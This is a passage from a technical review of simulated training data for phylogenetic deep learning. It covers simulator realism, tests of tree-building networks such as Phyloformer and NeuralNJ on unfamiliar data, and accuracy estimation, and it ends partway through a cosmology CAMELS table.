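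These findings help explain why more complex models were not reliably more realistic. Extra parameters improve only the features they control. A model with varying rates lets some positions evolve faster than others, but it assigns the rates independently, so fast positions do not cluster. Mixture models made the variety of amino acids at each position more realistic, but their average composition was wrong, so the network identified their alignments as simulated more easily than those from plain LG. The wrong composition surprised the team because the 256 profiles had been estimated from HOGENOM itself, and they did not find the cause. The trained network also scored 0.99 on alignments from a different simulator running the same model, so the problem was not specific to AliSim.

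### When a detectable difference affects the tree

A classifier may rely on a difference that has no effect on the inferred tree. Under the usual assumption of independent positions, the likelihood of a tree is a product over the columns of the alignment:

p(alignment | tree) = p(column 1 | tree) × p(column 2 | tree) × …

Reordering an alignment's columns does not change the product of their likelihoods, so serial correlation, the boosted trees' most useful feature, cannot change which evolutionary tree a standard likelihood method prefers. It could affect a neural network that uses the order of positions, but the developer can remove it by shuffling the columns. Baron and colleagues shuffled the columns before running their tree-building networks on real alignments. The networks still did worse on real data, so the order of positions cannot be the whole explanation.

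A classifier can also miss a difference that makes the inferred tree wrong. If four sequences have the letters A, A, G, G in one column, this suggests that the first two belong together, while A, G, A, G suggests that the first belongs with the third. Both columns are half A and half G, so Trost and colleagues' convolutional network would receive the same input for each. Shuffling the letters within every column of every real alignment would destroy the evidence about the tree, but the network would score exactly 0.5 when comparing the shuffled alignments with the originals.

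To test whether a missing feature matters, a developer can add it to the simulator and measure the change in tree error. *Robustness of Phylogenetic Inference to Model Misspecification Caused by Pairwise Epistasis* (Magee, Hilton and DeWitt, 2021) does this for pairs of positions that evolve together. Such pairs occur in RNA, which folds so that certain letters pair up, and a mutation in one letter breaks the pair unless its partner also changes. The team simulated 3,375 alignments, varying the numbers of paired and independent positions and the strength of pairing, and then inferred trees with a model that treats every position as independent.

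They measured the harm by fitting the equation

expected accuracy = g(n_i + r n_e)

where n_i is the number of independent positions, n_e is the number of paired ones, and g is a smooth curve fitted to the results. The quantity r is the worth of a paired position relative to an independent one. If r is negative, adding paired positions makes the tree worse. At realistic strengths of pairing, r was between 0.60 and 0.75, so 100 paired positions improved accuracy as much as 60 to 75 independent ones. Even at the most extreme strength, r was 0.45. The estimates were lower, at 0.33 to 0.47 for realistic strengths, when the team counted wrong branches in a single summary tree instead of averaging over the posterior.

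Magee and colleagues also measured how often posterior predictive tests detected the pairing. A statistic based on the strongest association between any two positions detected it in 16% of alignments at the weakest non-zero strength and in 95% at the most extreme. A general statistic for model fit detected it in less than a fifth of alignments, even at the most extreme strength. Neither rate was a good guide to the harm, and the first rose sixfold while r fell only from 0.75 to 0.45. The experiment used one tree and one model of pairing, so other forms of dependence between positions could do more damage.

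Other simulations also show that a wrong model does not always produce a less accurate tree. *Assessment of methods for amino acid matrix selection* compares trees by Robinson-Foulds distance, which counts the groupings of species found in one tree but not the other. For proteins simulated under the WAG replacement table, the average scaled distance from the true tree was 0.02 whether the researchers used WAG or the wrong tables. For proteins simulated under another model, using the wrong tables raised this distance from 0.04 to 0.09.

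Some of the increase in tree error may be unavoidable, because paired positions carry less independent evidence. Testing the existing model on sequences simulated with and without the new feature, using the same trees, gives the total increase. Training a second model on data with the feature shows how much of that increase is avoidable.

Baron and colleagues' results suggest that adding some realism to a simulator is useful. On simple Jukes-Cantor data, their networks were as accurate as IQ-TREE, a standard likelihood program. When they simulated proteins with different amino acid preferences at different positions, or DNA with indels, networks trained on those data produced more accurate trees than IQ-TREE. Such a result is weak evidence about real alignments unless the added features have realistic strengths. The developer can then repeat the classifier test to see whether the new simulator's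 sequences are also harder to distinguish from real ones.

### Fitting the simulator to real alignments

The easiest improvement is to take the simulator's settings from real data. *AliSim* (Ly-Trong, Naser-Khdour and colleagues, 2022) describes an option that does this for one alignment at a time. The program infers a tree and a substitution model from the real alignment, estimates how fast each position evolves, and simulates new sequences with the same gaps. Simulating a million sequences of 30,000 positions took 1.4 hours and 1.3 gigabytes of memory, while three older programs took 2 to 5 hours and 50 to 500 gigabytes. Inferring a tree for every real alignment takes additional computation.

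A developer who needs more variety can estimate a distribution for each setting and draw new values from it. *Accurate and Efficient Phylogenetic Inference through End-To-End Deep Learning* describes 29,000 training alignments made this way for a tree-building network. The substitution rates, letter frequencies and range of branch lengths came from real data, and the researchers limited the deletion rate to keep gaps below 30%. Drawing each setting separately can combine values that never occur together in nature. Trost and colleagues avoided this for their indel settings by sampling from the joint distribution, but the classifiers still recognised the results as simulated.

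Databases of inferred trees offer a wider range of settings. RAxMLGrove holds more than 70,000 trees, with their estimated model parameters, from analyses researchers ran on public web servers. In *Performance assessment of phylogenetic inference tools using PhyloSmew*, Höhler, Haag and colleagues (2025) found that several earlier evaluations of tree-building programs had chosen data by criteria that each covered at most 27% of the database. Their tool, PhyloSmew, sorts the entries by a measure of signal and samples across the range. They used it to simulate about 20,000 DNA alignments and also took 5,000 real ones from TreeBASE.

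The database does not include the alignments, so the team had to generate the gaps with a model. Simulated alignments without insertions and deletions (indels) had over 20% fewer distinct column patterns than the originals, and the team tuned the indel model to reduce the difference. The servers did not record where users' data came from, so some entries may be based on simulated sequences.

Höhler and colleagues then compared three likelihood programs: RAxML-NG, IQ-TREE2 and the faster FastTree2. On simulated data, the three were about equally close to the true tree, and FastTree2 was closest on the hardest alignments. On real alignments, the differences were much larger and RAxML-NG did best. A developer who looked only at the simulations might choose FastTree2 for its speed without learning that it could do worse on real data.

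Part of the disagreement came from the gaps. When the team simulated new alignments from TreeBASE trees and copied in the real gaps, the ranking of the programs moved closer to that on real data. Another part came from how the team defined the right answer. For real alignments, they used the highest-likelihood tree found by any program as the true tree, which favours programs that search most thoroughly for a high likelihood. When they judged the simulated alignments by the same rule, RAxML-NG and IQ-TREE2 did best there too. The differences were still smaller than on real data, so neither explanation accounts for the whole disagreement.

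### Simulating from inferred trees

AliSim's copying option and RAxMLGrove both involve a circularity, because the simulator uses a tree that someone inferred under a model of evolution. If that model is wrong, the tree may be wrong too, and any errors pass into the simulated data, where the developer treats the tree as the truth.

Trost and colleagues defend simulating along inferred trees. They argue that the maximum likelihood tree makes the real alignment as probable as possible under the model, so simulating from it should give similar alignments. But they acknowledge that errors in the inferred trees may account for some of the classifiers' success. Some of the protein simulations also had a mismatch, because the team inferred the trees under the LG model but simulated under mixture models, which usually imply longer branches.

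Even with a correct model, the inferred tree can be wrong when the data are limited. On simulated alignments, Höhler and colleagues found that RAxML-NG often returned a tree with a higher likelihood than the true one. To measure how such errors affect simulated sequences, a developer can simulate alignments from known trees, infer trees and parameters from those alignments, and use them to simulate a second set under the same model. If a classifier can distinguish the two sets, the difference must come from errors in the inferred trees and parameters. The effect could be larger on real data, because the model is also wrong there.

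Using trees inferred under several models would reduce the dependence on any one model, but it would not remove errors that the models share, such as those caused by treating positions as independent.

### More realistic gaps

Most simulators place indels uniformly along the sequence, at rates that do not depend on the letters there. In *Efficient algorithms for simulating sequences along a phylogenetic tree*, Wygoda, Moshe and colleagues (2025) explain that this assumption lets developers simulate indels and substitutions separately and then combine them. Developers can also combine real gaps with simulated letters, as Trost and colleagues did. Copied gaps are more realistic, but each pattern belongs to a particular set of sequences, so developers cannot directly reuse it for a tree of a different size.

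The alternative is to fit an indel model, which requires many simulations. SpartaABC tries many values for the insertion rate, deletion rate and indel lengths to find those whose simulated gaps resemble the real ones. A basic simulator rewrites the whole sequence for every indel, so its running time on a branch with k indels and a starting length of n grows as k(n + k). Wygoda and colleagues speed this up by recording the indels and updating the sequence once at the end of the branch. This shortens the fitting, but the model still assumes that indels are equally likely everywhere. Trost and colleagues' classifiers easily recognised the simulated indels, even though the simulations used settings fitted with SpartaABC.

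Alignment errors require a different remedy. *Detecting Interspecific Positive Selection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* trained OmegaAI, a network that detects positive selection, on simulated sequences realigned with a standard program instead of on the simulator's correct alignments. Realigning could also correct the unrealistically perfect gaps in Phyloformer 2's training data. But it adds an alignment run for every training example, and the network may learn one program's errors and do worse on alignments from another.

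Training on real alignments instead introduces other errors. *A deep learning–based score to evaluate multiple sequence alignments* reports that models trained on either simulated or real alignments did worse on the other kind. The real reference alignments were inferred, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors in the references.

### Generators learned from real sequences

Some generators learn from real proteins how positions depend on one another. A common choice is the Potts model, which gives each sequence a an energy:

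E(a) = −Σ h_i(a_i) − Σ J_ij(a_i, a_j)

Here a_i is the amino acid at position i, h_i measures how well each amino acid suits that position, and J_ij measures how well two amino acids suit a pair of positions. Sequences with lower energy resemble the real protein family more closely. To evolve a sequence under this model, the simulator in *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) proposes random mutations along each branch and accepts each with probability min(1, exp(−ΔE)), where ΔE is the change in energy. In *Towards coevolution-aware ancestral sequence reconstruction* (2026), the number of proposals is proportional to the branch length and the sequence length. The sequences evolve along a chosen tree, so the correct answer is still known.

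Blassel and colleagues generated two million training examples from a Potts model fitted to a real protein family. Such a model describes only that family, so a developer who wants a general tree-building network would need to fit many. The fitted model can also include a false dependence between two positions that vary together in the real sequences only because both changed once in a common ancestor.

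Neural networks can replace the fixed energy function. *Conditionally Site-Independent Neural Evolution of Antibody Sequences* (2026) describes CoSiNE, a model of how antibodies mutate. Its network takes the whole parent sequence as input and sets the mutation rates at each position, but the positions then change independently until the end of the branch. The resulting error grows with the square of the branch length. Dividing a branch of length t into k equal parts and rerunning the network for each would reduce the total error from roughly t² to k × (t/k)² = t²/k, but would take k times as much computation. The paper's more accurate sampling method goes further by making one mutation at a time.

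Generative adversarial networks turn the classifier test into a training method. One network generates data while another learns to distinguish them from real data, and the generator is adjusted until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. Braichenko and colleagues note that these networks have successfully reproduced population genetic alignments, but in September 2025 they knew of no learned simulator that had closed the gap for phylogenetics. A generator that produced realistic alignments without their trees would be of little use for training a tree-building network, which needs both. The developer would need to make it generate sequences along a given tree, then test it with a new classifier, since the generator was trained to fool the old one.

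Directed evolution experiments can provide a few real sequences with a known history, because the proteins mutate under selection from a known starting sequence. *Reconstruction of Ancestral Protein Sequences Using Autoregressive Generative Models* uses data from such experiments to evaluate a model that includes dependence between positions. The model reconstructed the starting sequence more accurately than a method that treats positions as independent. This comparison tests whether the added dependence improves an inference about real sequences, but the experiments cover far less evolutionary change than most phylogenies.

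## How tree-building networks perform on unfamiliar data

Researchers usually test tree-building networks on data from the same simulator used to train them. In the few tests on different data, performance depended heavily on how the data differed. Some networks tolerated a different substitution model about as well as likelihood methods did, but failed completely on branches longer than any in their training data.

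### From four species to whole distributions of trees

Four species have only three possible unrooted trees, so the first networks, around 2020, treated tree-building as classification. Suvorov and colleagues built one for DNA, and Zou and colleagues one for proteins. Both read four aligned sequences and output a probability for each tree. The order of the sequences is arbitrary, so Zou and colleagues trained on all 24 orderings of every example. In *Novel symmetry-preserving neural network model for phylogenetic inference* (2024), Tang, Zepeda-Nuñez and colleagues avoided the extra examples by adding the representations of paired species, since a sum is the same in either order.

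Treating each possible tree as a class doesn't scale, because ten species have about two million possible unrooted trees. Phyloformer, which Nesterenko and colleagues published in 2025, instead outputs an evolutionary distance for every pair of sequences, and a conventional algorithm turns the distances into a tree. *Accurate and Efficient Phylogenetic Inference through End-To-End Deep Learning* presents NeuralNJ, which builds the tree itself. It scores every pair of subtrees, joins the pair with the highest score, and repeats until one tree remains.

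Phyloformer 2 also joins pairs, but it gives each merge a probability and each new pair of branches a distribution of lengths. The probability of a whole tree is then a product over its merges:

q(tree | alignment) = Π q(merge k | earlier merges) × q(lengths k | merges up to k)

Phyloformer 2 computes its representations of the sequences once, before the first merge. Baron and colleagues rerun their network after every step, so each decision can depend on the partial tree. They tried building trees by merging subtrees, by adding one species at a time, and by splitting the species from the root downwards. Merging was the most accurate. With equal training time, all three methods fitted simulated data better than a retrained Phyloformer 2.

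| Network | Output | Training simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Suvorov and colleagues | Probabilities of three trees | DNA from four species |
| Zou and colleagues | Probabilities of three trees | 100,000 protein alignments from four species |
| Phyloformer | Distances between all pairs | About 200,000 protein alignments on birth-death trees |
| NeuralNJ | One tree, without branch lengths | 29,000 DNA alignments of 50 species, on random trees with exponential branch lengths |
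| Phyloformer 2 | A distribution over trees and branch lengths | Over a million protein alignments of 50 species on birth-death trees, then others of 10 to 170 species |
| Baron and colleagues | A distribution over trees, without branch lengths | Alignments of 25 to 65 species and 300 to 2,600 positions, with separate networks for simple DNA, DNA with indels, and proteins |

### Divergent sequences and short alignments

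Long branches are hard for every method because later substitutions overwrite earlier ones. Under the Jukes-Cantor model, two sequences separated by d substitutions per position differ at an expected proportion p of positions, where

p = ¾ (1 − e^(−4d/3))  and so  d = −¾ ln(1 − 4p/3)

The expected proportion is 0.55 at d = 1 and 0.736 at d = 3, and it can never exceed 0.75. In an alignment of 1,000 positions, the observed proportion typically differs from the expected one by about 0.014 due to chance. At d = 3, that is enough to push it past 0.75, where the formula gives no finite distance. Shorter alignments have larger fluctuations, so the problem starts at smaller distances.

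Zou and colleagues' classifier outperformed standard methods in several simulated settings. Grosshauser, Zaharias and Warnow re-evaluated it in 2021 and, according to Blassel and colleagues, showed that it underperformed on harder tasks with short sequences and long evolutionary times. Its success therefore did not extend to all the alignments a user might supply.

One of those settings was long-branch attraction, in which a method wrongly pairs two fast-evolving species because they share letters by chance. Tang and colleagues followed Zou and colleagues' design, in which each tree had two long branches, each paired with a short one. The short branches had lengths of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 substitution per position, and the long ones were 2, 10 or 40 times as long. When the ratio was 10 or 40, both teams' networks beat neighbour joining, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference.

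In this design, the tree that pairs the two long branches is wrong in every training example, so a network could learn the shortcut of never choosing it. Guessing between the other two trees would then be right half the time, compared with a third of the time when guessing among all three. The likelihood programs did not have this information. Researchers could detect the shortcut by testing the network on trees in which the two long branches belong together. Suvorov and Schrider (2024), in *Reliable estimation of tree branch lengths using deep neural networks*, note that networks can also do badly when the long branches are not sisters, and that adding training examples of such trees helps.

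Changing only the alignment length seems less harmful. Blassel and colleagues tested Phyloformer 2 on several lengths and saw no sign that it had overfitted to the training length. They therefore kept a single length when they later trained it on different numbers of species.

### A different substitution model or range of branch lengths

Suvorov and Schrider trained networks to estimate the five branch lengths of a four-species tree whose shape was already known. Each training set contained 150,000 simulated DNA alignments of 1,000 positions, and each test set contained 10,000. A multilayer perceptron received the frequencies of the 256 possible four-letter columns in an alignment, and a convolutional network received the alignment itself.

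The networks were trained under Jukes-Cantor and tested under GTR, which includes Jukes-Cantor as a special case, and then the reverse. Training on the simple model and testing on the general one did more harm than the reverse, and maximum likelihood showed the same asymmetry when set to the wrong model. The convolutional network was more sensitive to the change than the perceptron, especially on short branches averaging 0.01 substitutions per position. With Jukes-Cantor training and GTR test data, the networks did about as well as maximum likelihood on those short branches and better on branches averaging 0.1 and 1.

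A change in the range of branch lengths was far more damaging. Suvorov and Schrider trained networks on branch lengths between 0.1 and 1 and tested them on lengths between 1 and 2, and also tried the reverse. In both cases, the predicted lengths did not overlap the true ones. Maximum likelihood does not have this problem because it does not require a distribution of branch lengths in advance.

Networks can perform poorly even when their training data covers the right range of branch lengths, if the frequencies of those lengths are wrong. Suvorov and Schrider trained networks on exponentially distributed branch lengths with a mean of 1 and tested them on branch lengths with a mean of 0.1. The mean squared error for total tree length was 0.084, compared with 0.0031 for the best network trained on the correct distribution. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.29 and 0.06, on test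 trees with an average total length of 0.5.

The networks' errors on unfamiliar data have the same cause as their accuracy on familiar data. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs roughly the average branch length among training examples that resemble its input. If the alignment contains little information, this is close to the average of the whole training set. On branches between 0 and 0.001, for example, the predictions tended towards 0.0005. Predicting close to the average helps if the training lengths are similar to the true ones. For trees with branches between 1 and 10, the networks' mean squared error in total length was about 28, compared with about 154 for maximum likelihood.

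A Bayesian method gains the same advantage if its user specifies the right distribution of branch lengths. When branch lengths were exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the Bayesian program MrBayes had a mean squared error of 2.26 and the best network had 1.95, while maximum likelihood's was about ten times as large. Most of the networks' advantage over maximum likelihood therefore seems to come from training on the right distribution of branch lengths, which nobody knows for real data.

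These branch-length tests are cases of label shift. The usual correction reweights output probabilities, but Suvorov and Schrider's networks output single numbers. The practical remedy, as Suvorov and Schrider recommend, is to train on a wide range of branch lengths or a mixture of distributions.

### More species and differently generated trees

Phyloformer 2 at first overfitted to alignments of 50 species, the only size in its training data. Blassel and colleagues corrected this by training it further on alignments of 10 to 170 species, with 20,000 examples of each size. The corrected network was more accurate than the likelihood programs IQ-TREE and FastTree on test trees of 10 to 175 species from the same birth-death process.

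NeuralNJ had no such correction but still worked on alignments of 20 and 100 species. Its developers measured accuracy by normalised Robinson-Foulds distance, which divides the number of mismatched groupings by the largest possible number, 2n − 6 for n species. A distance of 0 means two trees have the same shape, and 1 means they share no groupings. They also tested a variant, NeuralNJ-MC, which samples many trees from the network and keeps the one with the highest likelihood.

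| Test alignments | RAxML-NG | Phyloformer | NeuralNJ | NeuralNJ-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 species, 1,024 positions | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.089 |
| 100 species, 256 positions | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 0.268 |

Only the number of species was unfamiliar here. The test alignments came from the same kind of random tree and the same substitution model as the training data, and both lengths were within the training range.

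In *Phylogenetic Tree Inference with Tropical Axial Attention*, Teska, Pasque and colleagues (2026) modified Phyloformer's attention mechanism, the part of the network that combines information from different positions and pairs of sequences. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, whereas tropical attention adds a score to each input and takes the largest result. They trained this network and small versions of Phyloformer and Phyloformer 2 on the same 10,000 alignments, which were simulated using birth-death trees and the LG protein model. Each alignment had 10 species and 250 positions.

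They then tested all three networks on larger trees from the same simulator and on a separately designed benchmark with 30 alignments of 40 species and 10 of 100 species. The benchmark used a different process to generate its trees, and its alignments had 500 positions and used a GTR substitution model. The table gives normalised Robinson-Foulds distances.

| Test data | Phyloformer | Phyloformer 2 | Tropical network |
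|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator, average over 10 to 100 species | 0.254 | 0.204 | 0.236 |
| Separate benchmark, 40 species | 0.310 | 0.107 | 0.130 |
| Separate benchmark, 100 species | 0.296 | 0.130 | 0.160 |

The benchmark was probably easier than the familiar test, although Teska and colleagues interpret the tropical network's relative improvement on it as robustness to distribution shift. Two of the three networks had lower errors on the benchmark than their averages on the familiar simulator. The benchmark's alignments had 500 positions, compared with 200 in the familiar test, and longer alignments contain more evidence. To measure how much the shift increases error, researchers would need a familiar test set that matches the benchmark in alignment length, number of species and amount of divergence. Even then, they could not separate the effect of the new trees from that of the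 new substitution model. LG describes proteins and GTR normally describes DNA, so the alphabet probably changed as well.

The evidence for the tropical network is stronger on branch lengths. Teska and colleagues also used the Kuhner-Felsenstein distance, the square root of the summed squared differences in branch length between two trees. On familiar data, Phyloformer had the lowest average distance, 0.724, compared with 1.135 for the tropical network. The order reversed on the 40-species benchmark, with 0.165 for the tropical network and 0.287 for Phyloformer. An easier test alone would not necessarily have reversed the order, but the experiment does not show which of the differences between the datasets did.

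### Gaps that the simulator places too well

Blassel and colleagues tested whether the perfectly placed gaps in Phyloformer 2's training data explained its weaker results on two collections of real proteins. They compared three versions of the same alignments: the published version, which had many misplaced gaps; a version realigned with PRANK, a program that tries to place gaps consistently with a tree; and a version realigned with PRANK using the accepted species tree as a guide.

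On the published alignments, Phyloformer 2 did much worse than the other methods, most of which treat gaps as missing data. With the ordinary PRANK alignments, it was slightly worse on the two problem collections, and with the guided alignments it was the most accurate method. The team acknowledges that the guided result does not measure accuracy in normal use, because nobody has the right tree in advance. The result is also circular, because PRANK placed the gaps using the same species tree that the team scored the results against, and a network that reads gaps could recover part of that tree from them.

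The experiment shows that Phyloformer 2 relies on gaps. In the PRANK alignments, 139,496 gap positions fitted its trees better than IQ-TREE's, 21,959 fitted IQ-TREE's better, and the rest fitted both equally well. Relying on gaps helps only if the alignment program places them correctly.

Baron and colleagues made the gaps in their training data more realistic. After simulating DNA with insertions and deletions, they discarded the correct alignment and realigned the sequences with the program kalign3, so the network trained on gaps that included the program's mistakes. They also hid an average of about an eighth of the letters to imitate missing data.

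### Judging a tree when the true one is unknown

For real alignments, researchers need a substitute for comparison with the true tree, such as the likelihood of the inferred tree. Likelihood can help detect a poor search, because if another tree scores much better under the same model, the program missed a better tree. It can't establish that the model is right. In some simulated tests of NeuralNJ, choosing a tree with higher likelihood also didn't give a tree closer to the true one.

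Another approach is to compare the network's distribution over trees with one from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through possible trees and, in a long enough run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Blassel and colleagues did this with the program RevBayes on one alignment of 50 sequences. Groupings that appeared in every RevBayes tree appeared in more than 60% of Phyloformer 2's trees, and groupings that never appeared in the RevBayes trees mostly appeared in under 30% of Phyloformer 2's. Phyloformer 2 was therefore less certain than it could have been. Its training penalises giving the right tree a low probability much more than spreading some probability over wrong ones, which favours less certain predictions.

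For their eight real data sets and the matching simulated ones, Baron and colleagues measured the difference between the network's distribution q and the distribution p from MrBayes by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(T₁, T₂)] + E[k(U₁, U₂)] − 2 E[k(T, U)]

Here the trees T come from p, the trees U come from q, and k is a similarity score that is higher when two trees share more groupings. If the two distributions are identical, the three terms cancel. The networks were underconfident, especially on the real data, where the discrepancy was larger. They still gave high probability to most groupings that MrBayes gave a probability of at least 0.9, so their main fault on unfamiliar data was too little confidence, which is safer than being confidently wrong.

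Agreement with Monte Carlo shows that a network reproduces the inference it was trained to make. Baron and colleagues compared a network and a Monte Carlo method that both assumed the Jukes-Cantor model, so if that model leads to a wrong tree, a perfect network will favour the wrong tree too. The team also ran the Monte Carlo program MrBayes on 100 simulated alignments for up to a billion steps, and in 15 cases it never visited the true tree. The average posterior was about as uncertain as a choice among 20,000 equally likely trees, so even perfect inference will often miss the exact tree.

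Many studies compare inferred trees with an accepted species tree, usually one that a likelihood program built from many genes joined together. The joined genes provide evidence that a single gene lacks, but a gene's history can differ from that of its species, so a correct gene tree may score badly. Using a likelihood program to build the reference tree may also favour likelihood methods, as *Accurate and Efficient Phylogenetic Inference through End-To-End Deep Learning* acknowledges.

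On bird genes, the average normalised distance from the reference was 0.78 for NeuralNJ's trees and 0.74 for trees from the likelihood program RAxML. NeuralNJ's developers attribute the gap between its simulated and real results partly to an ill-fitting substitution model and unrealistic distributions of trees and branch lengths. Those causes are plausible, but RAxML's distance was almost as large, so most of the distance can't be specific to the network. Across all four collections of real genes, the average distance was about 0.53 for NeuralNJ-MC and about 0.55 for RAxML.

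Teska and colleagues used a different measure for 11 real DNA alignments. Their networks output a distance for every pair of species, but not every set of distances can come from a tree. For any four species i, j, k and l, the distances along a tree must satisfy the four-point condition:

d_ij + d_kl ≤ max(d_ik + d_jl, d_il + d_jk)

The same must hold however the species are labelled, so the two largest of the three sums are equal. Teska and colleagues fitted a tree to the distances each network produced and measured how much the distances along the tree differed from them. On the first data set, the average difference was 0.007 for the tropical network, 0.036 for Phyloformer and 0.743 for Phyloformer 2.

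This measures whether a network's output is consistent with some tree, not whether that tree is correct. A network that gave every pair of species a distance of 1, whatever the alignment, would get a perfect score, because those distances fit a star-shaped tree with branches of length ½. The comparison is also less informative about the published Phyloformer 2, which builds a tree directly, so its output always fits one.

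Accurate distances do not guarantee an accurate tree. In a smaller experiment, Teska and colleagues trained several versions of their network on 1,000 alignments of 10 species. The full version's average distance error was only 0.06, but its trees had a normalised Robinson-Foulds distance of 0.95 from the true trees, close to that of a random tree.

A user can also check whether an inferred tree could have produced the real alignment. Blassel and colleagues simulated new sequences along each inferred tree and compared them with the real alignment by the proportion of letters that differed between pairs of sequences. The check flagged the two protein collections on which Phyloformer 2 had done worse. It can warn of a problem with a whole collection, but passing it doesn't confirm a particular tree, because different trees can give similar pairwise differences.

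### Networks and likelihood methods

Blassel and colleagues describe likelihood methods as immune to the shift between simulated training data and real data, because these methods have no training phase. They add that a network may not use a signal in real sequences if its training data lacked it, while maximum likelihood still can. But likelihood methods can also be misspecified. A program that assumes positions evolve independently may fit the wrong tree if they do not.

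Networks can avoid that assumption. Blassel and colleagues tested Phyloformer 2 on simulated proteins with pairs of positions that evolve together, with amino acid preferences that vary between positions, and with dependencies from a Potts model of a real protein family. After training on the relevant process, Phyloformer 2 typically had a third to a half of the error in tree shape that likelihood methods had.

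The size of this gain may not carry over to real proteins. Each test used data from the same simulator as the network's training data, and that simulator included a process missing from the likelihood programs' models. The data with paired positions also contained a mistake. A standard substitution model multiplies a matrix of exchange rates, R, by the letter frequencies, F, but the simulation used R × F × F. This made the dependence between positions stronger than in real proteins. Blassel and colleagues kept the data as an extreme example.

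Baron and colleagues still found an advantage over IQ-TREE on complex simulations when they gave IQ-TREE a more flexible model with varying rates. They did not use its 60-profile protein model, which took over an hour to infer one tree from 45 sequences of 1,000 positions. That slower model might have narrowed the gap on proteins.

Their method of combining trees may also have helped the networks. For each alignment, they drew eight trees from the network and kept only the groupings found in most of them. For IQ-TREE, they combined eight runs with different random seeds. A wrong grouping normally adds two to the Robinson-Foulds distance, one for the false grouping and one for the true grouping it displaces, whereas leaving it out adds only one. Including a grouping that has probability p of being right therefore adds 2(1 − p) to the distance on average, so omitting it is better when p is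 below ½. Uncertain groupings tend to vary across eight draws from a posterior, but repeated searches for the best tree may all return the same weakly supported grouping. This can't explain the whole gain, since the networks had the same advantage on Jukes-Cantor data but only matched IQ-TREE there.

Phyloformer 2 also beat likelihood programs that used the correct substitution model. Blassel and colleagues attribute this to the tree prior, which the network learned from training trees drawn from the same distribution as the test trees. Maximum likelihood does not use a tree prior, so a Bayesian program given the same prior would be a fairer comparison, as with Suvorov and Schrider's branch lengths. Users whose trees follow a different distribution may lose the advantage.

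Changing the prior is easy in a Bayesian program, but a network needs more training. Before the comparison with RevBayes, Blassel and colleagues trained Phyloformer 2 for another 10 hours on 72,007 trees from the prior that RevBayes used. Training a network saves computing time overall only if the network is used often enough. For alignments of 50 sequences, they estimate that simulating the data and training the network took as much computing time as about 230,000 IQ-TREE runs with a fixed model. For sampling 10,000 trees from the posterior, the break-even point against RevBayes was only 11 runs.

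NeuralNJ-MC combines the two approaches by generating candidate trees with the network and selecting among them by likelihood. The likelihood is calculated from the alignment itself, so this selection can correct some errors that come from the training data. But it makes the method about as slow as RAxML. On real genes, NeuralNJ took about a second per alignment, while NeuralNJ-MC took 105 to 177 seconds and RAxML 99 to 203. The likelihood also depends on a substitution model, which reintroduces that model's errors.

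### When the input is a tree

Biologists also use finished trees to estimate how often lineages split. A network can learn this task from simulated trees, but the trees it receives in practice contain errors. Suvorov and Schrider warn that mistakes in branch lengths carry over into estimates of speciation and extinction rates.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. If lineages split at a constant rate λ and none go extinct, the maximum likelihood estimate from a tree of n living species is

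λ = (n − 2) / L

where L is the total branch length in units of time. A tree with 102 species and a total length of 500 million years gives 100 / 500 = 0.2 splits per lineage per million years. If the tree-building method makes every branch 25% too long, the estimate falls to 100 / 625 = 0.16. A network trained on exact simulated trees would make a similar error if it had learned this relation. The developer could reduce the error by simulating sequences along each training tree, inferring the tree again from those sequences, and training on the inferred version with the original rate as the answer.

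Extinction causes a different problem because extinct lineages have no tips in a tree of living species. The tree's growth over most of its history therefore reflects the net rate r, which is the speciation rate λ minus the extinction rate. If the extinction rate is a fraction ε of λ, then λ = r / (1 − ε). When r is 0.1, λ is 0.1 without extinction but 1.0 if ε is 0.9. A network trained on simulations without extinction learns a relation between tree and speciation rate that does not hold when lineages go extinct, so it could greatly underestimate λ even from a perfectly accurate tree.

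### Checking a claim of robustness

A reader can use these checks on a paper that reports good results on unfamiliar data:

1. List every setting that differs between the training and test simulations. If only the random seed differs, the test says nothing about distribution shift. If many settings differ, it can't show which one mattered.
2. Look for a familiar test set of equal difficulty, with the same alignment length, number of species and divergence. The cost of the shift is the difference in error between the two sets.
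3. Compare the range of true answers in the test with the range in training, including branch lengths and tree shapes. Good results inside the range say little about answers outside it.
4. Check which method faces the unfamiliar process. When a network trained on dependent positions beats a program that assumes independence, the program is the one under test.
5. Check that the competing methods had a fair chance. A small retrained network may be much weaker than the published one, and a likelihood program may have a better model that the researchers left out because it was slow.
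6. For real alignments, find out how the researchers obtained the reference tree and whether any method in the comparison shares its assumptions or helped to build it.
7. Look at results for each data set and each training seed. An average over five protein collections can hide two on which the network fails.

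## Estimating accuracy when real answers are scarce or missing

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) explains that estimating accuracy without real answers is ill-posed unless the developer assumes something about how the real data differ from the simulated data. The estimate depends more on that assumption when the developer has fewer real answers.

### Testing on a second simulator

A developer with no real data can train a model on data from one simulator and test it on data from another that a different team wrote. The second simulator supplies as many known answers as the developer wants, and its quirks were not in the training data.

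Cosmologists have done this repeatedly with the CAMELS project (Cosmology and Astrophysics with Machine Learning Simulations), which has run thousands of small simulated universes, most of them cubes about 120 million light years across. The simulations are too coarse to follow individual supernovae and black holes, which push gas out of galaxies. Each suite of simulations therefore uses its own approximation of this process, called feedback, and usually its own computer code.

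In most of the tests, a network estimates Ωm, the fraction of a simulated universe's energy density that is matter, and σ8, a measure of how unevenly that matter is spread. Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues (2021), in *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, used maps of total mass from two simulation suites, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) used the absorption lines that hydrogen between galaxies leaves in the light of distant objects. Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, took a network that another team had trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies and ran it unchanged on a new suite, CROCODILE. In the table, R² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average.

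| Input and suites | Score | Ωm, familiar suite | Ωm, new suite | σ8, familiar suite | σ8, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass maps, IllustrisTNG to SIMBA | Average error | 3.4% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
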